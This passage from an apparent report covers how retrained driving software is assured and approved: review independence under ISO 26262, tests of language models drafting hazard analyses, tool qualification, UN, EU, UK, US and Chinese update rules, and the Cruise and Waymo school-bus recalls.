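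Salako and Muhammad also test the assumption that failures are independent. A vehicle may make thousands of correct decisions in a row because the road is empty and the weather is fine. Once the assessor allows for such easy stretches, a longer run without failures raises her confidence only up to a point. After that it lowers her confidence, because a very long run suggests that conditions were easy.

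*CUBICS* (2026) partly addresses this problem by estimating the failure probability separately for each type of situation. A team could then see that most of its failure-free miles came from quiet roads and few from construction zones. After retraining the road-worker detector, the team might keep more of the old evidence for an empty motorway than for a lane closure, if its tests supported the distinction. But each estimate rests on fewer miles, and the team can separate the miles this way only if the logs include the software version and driving conditions for every decision.

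## Whether safety analysis and review can be automated

Computers can rerun a developer's simulations overnight, but people still decide which hazards matter, write most of the safety argument and review it. This human work largely determines how soon a retrained model can go on the road. To shorten the wait, a company can involve reviewers earlier and automate parts of the work. Automating review is riskier than automating drafting, because a reviewer may still catch a mistake in a drafted analysis, while there may be no later check to catch a gap that a review tool misses or a release that it wrongly approves.

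### Reviewers inside and outside the team

Many software teams use Scrum, an agile method in which a small group delivers working software after each "sprint" of one to four weeks and checks the quality of its own work along the way. Researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology developed a variant, SafeScrum, for software that needs certification under IEC 61508. *Quality assurance in scrum applied to safety critical software* (2016) reports that Scrum's own checks were insufficient in an industrial project. The researchers analysed the standard, consulted an independent assessor and worked with the team to define tasks for a quality assurer within the team. The assessor stays outside the team, but *Scrum and IEC 60880* (2013) lists the assessor, the developers and the customer as the three key roles.

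For the road-worker update, the quality assurer could check during the sprint that someone had inspected the new labels and linked each requirement to a test. The assessor would judge whether the finished argument justified putting the detector on the road.

ISO 26262 defines four degrees of independence for such reviews:

- I0 and I1: the reviewer is a different person from the author. The standard recommends the review at I0 and requires it at I1.
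- I2: the reviewer comes from another team and reports to a different direct superior.
- I3: the reviewer comes from another department or company, and is independent of the project in management, resources and authority over the release.

According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, the required degree of independence generally rises with the integrity level. An assessment at level D, the strictest, needs I3. The review of the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) always needs I3, which makes sense because that analysis determines the integrity level.

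The safety manager, who plans and coordinates the safety work, can belong to the team. ZVEI's *Introduction to the combined Application of Agile & Safety in Automotive Software Development* (2021) even allows the product owner, who ranks the team's tasks, to be the safety manager. One person then prioritizes both new features and safety work, which makes the outside assessor more important.

Short sprints also make it easier to assess a project while it is under way, as ZVEI recommends. Each sprint goes through the whole process, so an assessor can soon see how the team validates its software. In a sequential project, she would have only a plan to judge until validation began. However, an assessor who comments every two weeks may start suggesting solutions and later have to judge her own ideas. She can reduce this risk by explaining what is wrong and letting the team decide how to fix it.

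### Checks that follow fixed rules

Part of a reviewer's work is clerical, and a company can write it as rules that software applies to every build. For the road-worker update, the rules might include these:

- Every hazardous event that could injure someone has a safety goal.
- Every safety requirement has a test, and this version of the detector has passed it.
- Nobody has reviewed their own work, and the reviewer of the HARA belongs to another department.
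- The tests have run every branch of the planner's hand-written code.

If any rule fails, the software blocks the release. Zeller notes that people usually check by hand whether the safety argument matches the configuration about to be released. A computer can compare the version numbers in seconds. According to ZVEI, automated testing throughout development also prevents teams from cutting tests to save time just before a deadline.

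Coverage measures show which parts of the code the tests have run. Suppose the planner slows down if it sees a worker or a barrier. One test with a worker and one with neither would run both branches. Modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter measure, also requires a test with only a barrier, to show that a barrier alone makes the vehicle slow down. These measures reveal little about a neural network, which performs much the same calculations on every image, so its developers count test images for each condition instead.

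A rule can also calculate the integrity level from a HARA's ratings for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Higher numbers mean more danger, and the table in ISO 26262 is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while a lower total requires only ordinary quality management. If a fault stops the vehicle from braking for pedestrians in the city, the ratings might be S3, E4 and C3, which give level D.

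The software will always add the ratings correctly, but it cannot check whether they make sense. If an engineer splits the event into narrow scenarios, such as a pedestrian at a roundabout in fog, each one is rare. Rating a scenario E2 lowers the total to 8, so the same fault now gets level B. Someone has to notice that the danger has not changed. Similarly, an automated rule can check that a reviewer signed a document but not that she read it carefully.

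### Hazard analyses drafted by GPT-4

Language models can attempt work that has no fixed rules. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, by Nouri and Cabrero-Daniel, first explored whether one could carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and concluded that expert review remained crucial. *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, by Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), describes a working prototype that developed the idea using OpenAI's GPT-4.

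The researchers began by asking the model to analyse two functions without a description or instructions. The results were reasonable for automatic emergency braking, which many public documents describe, but wrong for a newer function that steers around obstacles. They therefore used the newer function for their tests, since good results on a familiar one might only show that the model had seen a published analysis. The same doubt applies to *Aegis* (2024), a system of several cooperating language-model agents for hazard analysis, safety requirements and test planning, which its developers tailored to emergency braking.

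One language-model pipeline divides the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) into steps, because a single prompt gave poor results. The user supplies a description of the function, and a script passes each of the model's answers to the next prompt. The model proposes malfunctions and scenarios, describes the hazardous events, rates their severity and writes safety goals. Ordinary code combines the scenarios with the malfunctions, because that step requires completeness rather than creativity. The pipeline produced a draft in less than a day, not counting expert review.

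Nine safety experts from three companies then reviewed 20 of the hazardous events, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them, and made 71 comments. One entry involved a truck approaching from the left, but the model's explanation of the severity referred to "a large stationary object". One expert asked whether the analysis had covered sharp turns, and another warned that overly narrow scenarios could artificially lower the exposure ratings. The draft did well on having a safety goal for every harmful event because ordinary code, rather than the model, ensured this.

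The experts disagreed about whether the analysis had found all the relevant events. One gave it the lowest score because he could see no systematic method behind the scenarios. After learning that a language model had written the analysis, he added that people had no systematic method either and that finding scenarios was more like a craft. Any author would therefore find it hard to produce a complete list, and reviewers cannot easily check whether a draft is complete.

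In a second version, the researchers added a carmaker's detailed internal process and had the model explain its assumptions. Four engineers tried it on an unpublished function. They found most safety goals well structured, but some were irrelevant or did not fully cover the hazard. The researchers decided against letting the model discard irrelevant goals because it might also discard one the vehicle needed.

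Later projects focus on giving models better information. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) has the model retrieve relevant safety documents before it answers. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) links drafts to their sources so that auditors can trace them. Both approaches help when a model lacks information, but a model with the right documents can still assess a risk incorrectly.

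### Newer models on 3,000 industrial cases

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 3,000 cases from real automotive projects, all about a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. Certified engineers had written the original analyses, and two more reviewed each case. The researchers gave each of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three worked examples and 1,000 test cases to analyse. They ran every model twice, once with a direct prompt and once with a prompt asking it to write out its reasoning first.

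The table compares the best scores for the risk ratings with those of a few simple rules. One rule assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common ratings equally.

| Rating | Best language model | Simple rules | Model runs that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
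| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Integrity level | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The dangerous mistakes are those that would exempt a hazard from the extra safety work that ISO 26262 requires. With the direct prompt, the models assigned only ordinary quality management to 14.9 per cent of the cases that experts had placed at levels A to C. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the figure rose to 41 per cent. In other cases, they rated the hazard too high. In one, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The model rated the situation as hard to control and assigned level D instead of B, which would waste effort but not endanger anyone.

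The models were much better at listing who might be hurt than at describing how an event unfolds. Most runs scored above 0.9 on the first task, but the best score on the second was only 0.2. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models produce plausible accounts of hazards. The benchmark may explain some of the low scores on the second task. In one published example, the experts' answer mentions a downhill road, but the scenario printed with it mentions only an urban road.

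These results are a good reason to review a model's ratings before accepting them, but they cover one kind of malfunction and one simple way of using each model. Nobody had trained the nine models for the task, and a newer or specially trained model could do better. A developer would need to test its own tool on its own past analyses.

### Finding gaps and checking another model's work

A tool that only suggests missing hazards does not need to be as accurate as one that does the analysis itself. If 25 of its 30 suggestions are useless, engineers lose some time but gain five hazards to consider. For this reason, one engineer who tried the 2024 prototype preferred too many options to too few. The benefit depends on engineers doing their own search first, because if they treat the tool's list as complete, they will miss any hazards it omits.

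Using one model to check another is harder to justify. Wu and colleagues used a language model to score the written answers and compared its scores with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. The rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. A second scoring model from a different company agreed with the experts about equally well, so there was little sign that the first favoured models of its own family. However, the scoring model was given the experts' answer. Nobody has such an answer for a new function, so this test does not show that a model would detect a hazard missing from a new analysis.

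Suppose, using invented figures, that an author overlooks 10 per cent of hazards and an independent reviewer overlooks 10 per cent of those, leaving 1 per cent undetected. If the same model writes and reviews the analysis, it might overlook 80 per cent of the hazards it missed the first time, which would leave 8 per cent. Having a model from another company review the analysis may help, but both models were probably trained on much of the same public text and could miss the same hazards in new functions.

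A simulator is a more independent checker. Nouri describes a pipeline in which a language model writes driving code, a simulator runs the code through test scenarios, and the model uses the results to correct the code. The corrections increased the number of tests passed by 9.2 per cent. But a simulator tests only the scenarios that someone has included, so it cannot show whether a list of hazards is complete.

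### Tool confidence levels

ISO 26262 requires a team to assess the software tools it relies on for safety work. The team first considers whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the vehicle or let one go undetected. If so, it estimates how likely someone is to catch the tool's error. This assessment gives the tool a confidence level from TCL1 to TCL3, and the team needs more evidence to trust a tool at a higher level. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, either because it cannot cause harm or because other checks would almost certainly catch its errors.

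The level depends on how a team uses the tool, so the same language model could fall into all three. The levels below are illustrative.

| Use of the model | What happens if it makes an error | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting extra hazards after a full manual analysis | Engineers still have their own complete analysis | TCL1 |
| Drafting an analysis that experts then review | Experts correct wrong entries but may not notice missing ones | TCL2 |
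| Deciding which old test results remain valid | Nobody repeats a test that the model wrongly left out | TCL3 |

To qualify a tool, a team can validate it with tests, examine how its maker developed it, or rely on a record of successful use. All three methods are difficult with a commercial language model. Its answers vary from one run to the next, its maker may disclose little about its training, and a new version can behave differently. The team would have to keep using the version it had tested and repeat the tests before switching to another, much as it does with a retrained pedestrian detector.

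Ordinary build tools need this assessment too. ZVEI applies it to tools that integrate and test each change automatically, and adds that the tools' output may not go straight into production.

### Writing and approving the safety argument

A safety case may seem easier for a language model to write, since much of it is text summarising existing evidence. Engineers often start from a general argument pattern and fill in the details. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which presents patterns for driving models that combine vision and language, cites work by Odu and colleagues on using language models to fill in such patterns.

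Nouri accepts that language models often produce satisfactory results when writing safety arguments, but advises against relying on them yet. Writing the argument is the last opportunity to discover that evidence is missing or contradictory, and that opportunity is lost if a model hides a gap with fluent text. For example, a model might cite the detector's good average score as evidence that it detects road workers well, though nobody had tested it on them separately. Nouri discussed possible uses of language models with 29 people from carmakers, suppliers and other companies, and considered how much qualification each use would require. He regards hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), code generation and monitoring in operation as feasible uses for now, with safeguards such as expert review.

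Supporters of automation can point out that people also miss gaps, especially in the fourth revision of a long document. A tool applies the same check to every page, and it can trace every claim to its evidence after each change. This is a strong argument for having a tool search the safety case for gaps before people review it, but a weaker one for letting the tool approve the case, because approval also requires deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

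### Time saved and attention lost

Faster drafting saves less time overall if the draft takes longer to review. Suppose a HARA takes four weeks to write and two to review. If a model writes the draft in a day, the total falls from six weeks to just over two. But if the draft contains so many irrelevant entries that the review takes twice as long, the total is just over four weeks. The engineers who tested the 2024 prototype had to spend time reading and filtering its suggestions.

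Reviewers may also become less careful when a tool is usually right. A company can measure this by planting errors in some drafts before the review. Suppose reviewers find 17 of 20 planted errors and 34 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, they have found about 85 per cent of the real errors, and about six remain. The test should include omissions, which the company can create by deleting known hazards from a draft. Otherwise it would not measure how well reviewers notice missing hazards.

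## Who must approve an update under the law

Even after a company's own reviewers accept the retrained road-worker detector, the company may still need a public authority's approval to install it. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and must revisit that approval for some later software changes. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator acts afterwards if a vehicle turns out to have a safety defect. China requires approval before a manufacturer updates automated driving functions. Under type-approval rules, the manufacturer generally decides first whether a change is large enough to involve the authority, which is hard to judge for a retrained model.

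### UN Regulation 156 and type-approval extensions

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates for vehicles in general. An authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, the processes it uses to check, record and deliver updates. The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority also approves each vehicle type. Among other things, the vehicle must accept only authentic updates, and if a wireless update fails, it must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

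For every update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, confirm that it is compatible with their configuration and work out which other systems depend on the changed one. It then records whether the update affects a type-approved system, for instance by altering a parameter used in the approval or adding a function the approved vehicle did not have. The manufacturer must return to the approval authority if the update does affect such a system; otherwise it releases the update and keeps the assessment on file, where the authority can inspect it later.

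The road-worker update is a borderline case. It adds no function and leaves the ODD unchanged, but it alters the vehicle's response to pedestrians, which was part of what the authority assessed. One engineer could reasonably conclude that the update improves behavior the approval documents already describe, while another could conclude that the authority needs to see new test results.

The treaty behind these regulations, the 1958 Agreement, sets out what an authority can do when a manufacturer reports a change:

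- It can revise the approval, which means updating the documents on file without new tests.
- It can extend the approval to the changed vehicle, usually after further inspections or tests.
- It can decide that the vehicle needs a new approval.

Regulation 156 also introduced an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. The manufacturer must change the number when a modification leads to an extension or a new approval, but not for smaller changes. Two cars with the same number may therefore run detectors with different weights. An inspector can tell from the number which approval the software belongs to, but must consult the manufacturer's records to find the exact version.

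Regulation 157 applies these rules to automated lane keeping, the kind of Level 3 motorway system that BMW sells. The maximum speed it covers rose from 60 km/h to 130 km/h in 2023. The authority examines both the vehicle and the manufacturer's safety management system (the organisation-wide processes for managing safety over the product's life). In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments on software identification and updates in Regulation 156 and on safety management in Regulation 157, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of UN vehicle rules.

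Countries that apply a UN regulation accept one another's approvals, so one country's authority may decide on an update for vehicles driven in another. One proposal for lane-keeping systems would give other countries' authorities at least 30 days' notice before an approval that covers their territory. GlobalAutoRegs records that the vehicle makers' and suppliers' associations opposed mandatory notice but were willing to share safety documents during the process. If such a rule also applied to extensions of existing approvals, it would add a month to some updates.

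### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two instruments on automated driving systems. They contain largely the same safety requirements but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose parties include the EU countries, Japan and Britain, and provides for type approval and mutual recognition. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China. It is a common template that binds manufacturers in a country only after that country turns it into national law.

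Reports differ on when the rules take effect because there are two instruments. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said "roughly one month", which pointed to July 2026, but didn't specify which instrument it meant. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quoted a UN official who expected January 2027. The July date fits the global technical regulation, because such regulations normally take effect about a month after formal notification (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

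The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The draft will be adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. The treaty has 62 parties, so 13 would have to object to block it. Those that took part in the June vote supported it unanimously, so the regulation will very probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. Until then, no authority can grant an approval under it.

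Both instruments require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system and submit a safety case. The case must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A late amendment to the global version, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. It also replaced a reference to the "approval authority" with "assessment", presumably because countries with self-certification have no such authority.

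The rules set few fixed pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that, when the drafts were presented in March 2026, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, gives examples of the general wording, such as the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". This approach suits many different designs, but it makes updates harder to judge, because under Regulation 185 an authority has to decide whether a long argument still holds instead of running the new version and comparing the results with a numerical limit.

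After release, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the reportable events. The authority might therefore learn of a cluster of near misses with road workers before the company has finished retraining the detector, and could ask what the company is doing about the weakness.

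The framework also assumes that a vehicle does not learn in ways that change its driving in real time. Any change that training makes to the model's behaviour therefore comes in a separate version, which a company can test and an authority can identify.

### The missing threshold for updates

Regulation 185 will use the 1958 Agreement's ordinary procedure for revising, extending or replacing an approval. That procedure determines what an authority can do about a reported change, but not how much a retrained model may differ from the approved one before it needs another assessment.

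In spring 2026, the drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds", under practical implementation, among the topics for later work, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The topic was still on the list of second-phase work that the group issued in September, along with end-to-end AI systems. The second-phase group is due to meet for the first time in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

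A guidance document accompanies the two instruments. It covers subjects such as approval procedures, safety cases and monitoring, and gives manufacturers and authorities examples of suitable evidence. The World Forum received it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The drafters intended it to explain the existing requirements without adding new ones. It could therefore help an authority interpret a threshold, but a binding threshold would require amending the regulation.

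End-to-end networks make it harder to define which updates need approval. A rule could require approval whenever a manufacturer changes the perception software, for example, but retraining an end-to-end network changes perception and planning together. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the group first identify the problems such systems pose, then discuss possible requirements, and only afterwards amend the text. In its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan mentions that it is hard to see how the network makes decisions and to find the cause of an accident.

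If a supplier retrains the detector in a driving system used in ten car models, the update may affect ten whole-vehicle approvals held by several carmakers. Britain has suggested considering separate approval of the driving system as a technical unit, as already happens with tyres and lamps. An authority could then assess the shared part of the update once. Britain acknowledges in its paper that it may be unclear who is legally responsible and that the requirements may be difficult to divide. Braking distance, for instance, depends on both the car and the detector.

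### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has had its own type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally covered vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. As in the UN system, manufacturers must report changes to the approved particulars, and the authority can revise or extend the approval or require a new one.

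Under the 2022 text, vehicles are the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects, including the "system characteristics and design" of the ADS. Replacing the camera with a different kind of sensor would clearly change the design. Retraining the detector on construction-zone images changes the weights but leaves the design mostly unchanged, so a manufacturer could argue that the type is the same. The authority might still want an extension, since the test results in its file were obtained with the old weights.

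The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service, not with the previous software version. An update could therefore make a very safe vehicle twice as dangerous without the risk counting as unreasonable. A developer's own release criteria may be stricter, as Waymo's are.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation, which the Secretary of State may grant to a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet this test. This duty continues through every update, including those the company considers minor.

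The Act does not set a threshold for updates and leaves detailed requirements to regulations. It allows the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Under the Act, giving false safety information or withholding safety information can be a criminal offence. A company that knew its new detector often missed wheelchair users and hid this from the authorities could therefore face prosecution as well as the loss of its authorisation. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

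### The United States and California

American federal law does not require government approval for a new vehicle or a new software version. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, none of which sets requirements for how an automated driving system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate later and order a recall.

If the robotaxi company decides that the old detector's failure to see road workers is a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy, which can be the retrained detector. NHTSA does not have to approve the remedy first, although it can investigate whether the remedy works. If the company instead regards the misses as ordinary limits of performance, it can generally install the same software without notifying the agency. The legal duty depends on what was wrong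 with the old version, so an update that fixes no particular problem but introduces a new danger may escape NHTSA's attention until an incident occurs.

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to continue the collection with changes. The report form has included a field for the driving system's version, but companies have been able to claim that their answer is confidential. When they do, outsiders cannot tell whether crashes became more common after a particular release.

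The global technical regulation will not change this by itself. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy it into federal law, partly because federal standards must be specific and objective. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft and on possible domestic action. In July 2026 it also began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, driving in work zones and improving systems after deployment. Comments are open until July 2027. The guidance could shape what companies record about an update but would not require them to wait for permission.

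States control whether automated vehicles may operate on their roads. In California, a company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, and a robotaxi service also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. The deployment permit is tied to an ODD, so a company needs the department's approval before it adds new areas, higher speeds or other conditions outside that ODD. Retraining the detector for the same streets does not in itself change those conditions, but the company would need approval to use the detector to enter construction zones that its permit excluded.

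Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the department. The department can restrict or suspend a permit, so the company has good reason to explain a large update in advance even when no rule requires it.

### China

China's approach to automated driving updates is the strictest of those compared here. An opinion issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in 2021 forbids manufacturers to add or update automated driving functions over the air without approval. A 2022 notice from the ministry set up a filing system with different treatment for different updates:

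- If an update does not affect the vehicle's approved technical parameters, the manufacturer files it and can then go ahead.
- If it does affect them, the manufacturer also has to submit evidence that the vehicle still meets the requirements.
- If it concerns automated driving at Level 3 or above, the manufacturer needs the ministry's approval.

On a plain reading, the third category includes a retrained road-worker detector, even when its interface and ODD are unchanged. In 2025, the ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued further rules on updates and recalls. A company that uses an over-the-air update to remove a defect must also file the update with the market regulator as a recall.

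In China, a mandatory national standard on software updates, broadly similar to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. China is also preparing a regulation on automated driving systems. Its representative told the UN working party that this regulation builds on the global technical regulation but has additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China may therefore have more specific tests than Europe as well as a stricter rule on prior approval.

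The table applies three of these systems to the road-worker detector, assuming that the ODD is unchanged and that the company considers the old detector's misses a safety defect.

| Legal system | Who is told | Who approves | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UN type approval | The authority that approved the vehicle, if the update affects the approval | That authority, or the manufacturer alone if the approval is unaffected | Before |
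| US federal law | NHTSA, within five working days of the company's decision that there is a defect | The manufacturer | Reporting need not delay release |
| China | The industry ministry, and the market regulator because of the defect | The industry ministry | Before |

### The case for auditing the organisation

Frequent releases would quickly overwhelm an authority that reviewed each one in detail. As an invented example, suppose ten developers each release an update every two weeks, and a team of officials takes four weeks to review one. The authority would receive 260 updates a year, and each team could review 13, so it would need 20 teams. Each developer would also have two newer versions ready by the time it received an answer on one update. The authority could hire more people, but engineers who understand these systems are scarce, and developers want to hire them too.

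An audit can also find problems that a test of the finished vehicle would miss. An official at a test track might see the vehicle stop for a dummy in a bright vest, while an auditor could ask about practices that affect every later version, such as how the company checks its labels, whether the people who train the model can see the verification images, and who can overrule a failed test.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to the UN group on artificial intelligence that manufacturers should have an audited AI management system. This system would cover data, model development, verification, change control and monitoring in operation, alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. One aim of the proposal is to avoid requiring a new approval every time a manufacturer updates a model.

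Manufacturers support audits but object to repeating them. In September 2026, three industry associations opposed a plan to have a single authority issue both a vehicle's approval and the certificates for its management systems, because a manufacturer with approvals in several countries would then need two or three audits of the same system. The associations wanted authorities to be free to agree to accept one another's certificates. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has since proposed mutual recognition of safety management certificates. This would avoid repeated audits, but one careless audit could then affect vehicles in many countries.

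### The case for approving each significant change

If a company releases an update every two weeks, a three-year certificate covers 78 releases. The auditors see how the company handled some earlier updates and have to trust that it will handle later ones equally well. A sound process can still produce a bad model. One of the models that Luo and colleagues retrained planned better routes but hit pedestrians more often in simulated driving. A company whose approved procedure checked only the planned routes could have followed every step and released that model. An official who reviewed the update itself could have asked for a simulated driving test.

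The manufacturer also has a direct interest in classifying its update as minor. Its customers would then get the road-worker update this week, without the wait and possibly more tests that a significant update would require.

Small changes can also add up without any of them crossing the threshold for approval. Suppose a manufacturer needs approval only if an update raises the estimated collision risk by more than 5 per cent, and it releases 26 updates in a year that each raise the risk by 2 per cent. None needs approval, but by the end of the year the risk is 1.02²⁶, or about 1.67, times what it was. The rule should therefore compare each new version with the last one the authority approved. In this example, the third update would then need approval.

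The law could require approval for certain kinds of change, such as a new sensor, a wider ODD or a new driving function. This threshold is easier to enforce than one based on behaviour because an official could check for each change from the documents, but it would miss retraining, which involves none of them. A threshold based on behaviour would catch retraining that substantially changes how the vehicle drives, for example by requiring approval if results for any group of road users worsen by a set amount. The authority would then depend on the developer's simulator and choice of groups, so it would need to audit both.

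The two approaches therefore work better together. The manufacturer could send the authority a short record of every release, with its test results for a fixed set of scenarios, and wait for approval only when a release crossed a threshold. The authority could review a random sample of the other releases. If officials examined one in ten of the 260 yearly updates in the earlier example, they would need two teams instead of 20, and no company could be sure that a doubtful classification would go unnoticed.

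Urgent fixes need a faster route, because vehicles with a known dangerous fault would otherwise stay on the road while the company waited for approval. The company could slow vehicles near construction zones until the retrained detector is approved, but no such restriction would work for a fault in ordinary braking, for instance. In that case, the law could let the company release the correction to part of the fleet and require the authority to decide within days whether to allow a wider release.

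Monitoring can also lead the authority to review an update after its release. The Commission's October proposals would make it clearer how findings in operation lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. Under such a rule, an update that the company had called minor could lose that status if late detections of road workers rose after its release. This would correct some wrong classifications, but only after the public had been exposed to the updates.

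Until the second-phase group agrees on a threshold, each authority must decide for itself which retrained models need an extension under Regulation 185. If one country's authority is more lenient, manufacturers have a reason to apply there, and other countries that apply the regulation must generally accept the result. The World Forum's working party has set up workshops, which first met on 15 October 2026, to help authorities apply the rules uniformly. The workshops can recommend an interpretation and propose amendments, but they cannot approve or reject an update.

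## What updates on public roads have shown

Most of what the public knows about faulty software updates comes from recalls. The manufacturer's recall report to NHTSA, the American regulator, describes the defect, the remedy and the main dates. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software. The operator owns the cars and can update them wirelessly, so it often finishes the repair before filing the report.

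### Cruise's response after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over after a crash is often sensible, because a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash. Nouri and colleagues mention a human safety driver as one possible safeguard in situations this complex.

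California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without another such crash to confirm the improvement with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone.

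Engineers can restage the collision in simulation or on a track and check that the car now stays still. Showing that the software will correctly recognise the next unusual collision is much harder. Cruise's fix never had a real test in driverless service, because its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before that service had resumed. Until then, the suspension protected the public whether or not the new software worked.

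### A release that made cars pass school buses

In Texas and other states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses but set off again too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Engineers had changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An older feature makes the car move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. When the car was waiting for a school bus, the new predictions could cause the software to treat the car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

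A team that reassessed only the prediction component could easily have missed this. The new predictions might have been more accurate on average and within every limit in a safety contract, since the error did harm only when an older rule acted on it. Impact analysis would have found the problem only if someone had thought of both that rule and school buses. Waymo's release process covers the whole system, but it did not stop this release either. A full evaluation can reveal such an interaction only if the tests include the right scene, here a car that has already stopped for a bus and has to keep waiting.

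Monitoring after release found a problem that the release process had missed. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past while the stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigated why such events had become more common and identified the cause. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule. After what Waymo describes only as "successful validation", the company installed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

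The process took eight weeks, but only six days passed between the committee's decision and the first installations. Before the decision, engineers had spent more than five weeks noticing the pattern, finding the cause and writing the correction. Faster assessment and approval would therefore have saved little time in this case, while a better indicator for school buses might have saved weeks.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. The agency thought other incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded Waymo cars that failed to stop, which gave the school district a count that didn't depend on Waymo's sensors or on how Waymo classified the events.

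### Violations after the hotfix

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place to solve the problem. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo only began installing the hotfix on 5 November, so some of the cars in these five violations may still have been running the old version.

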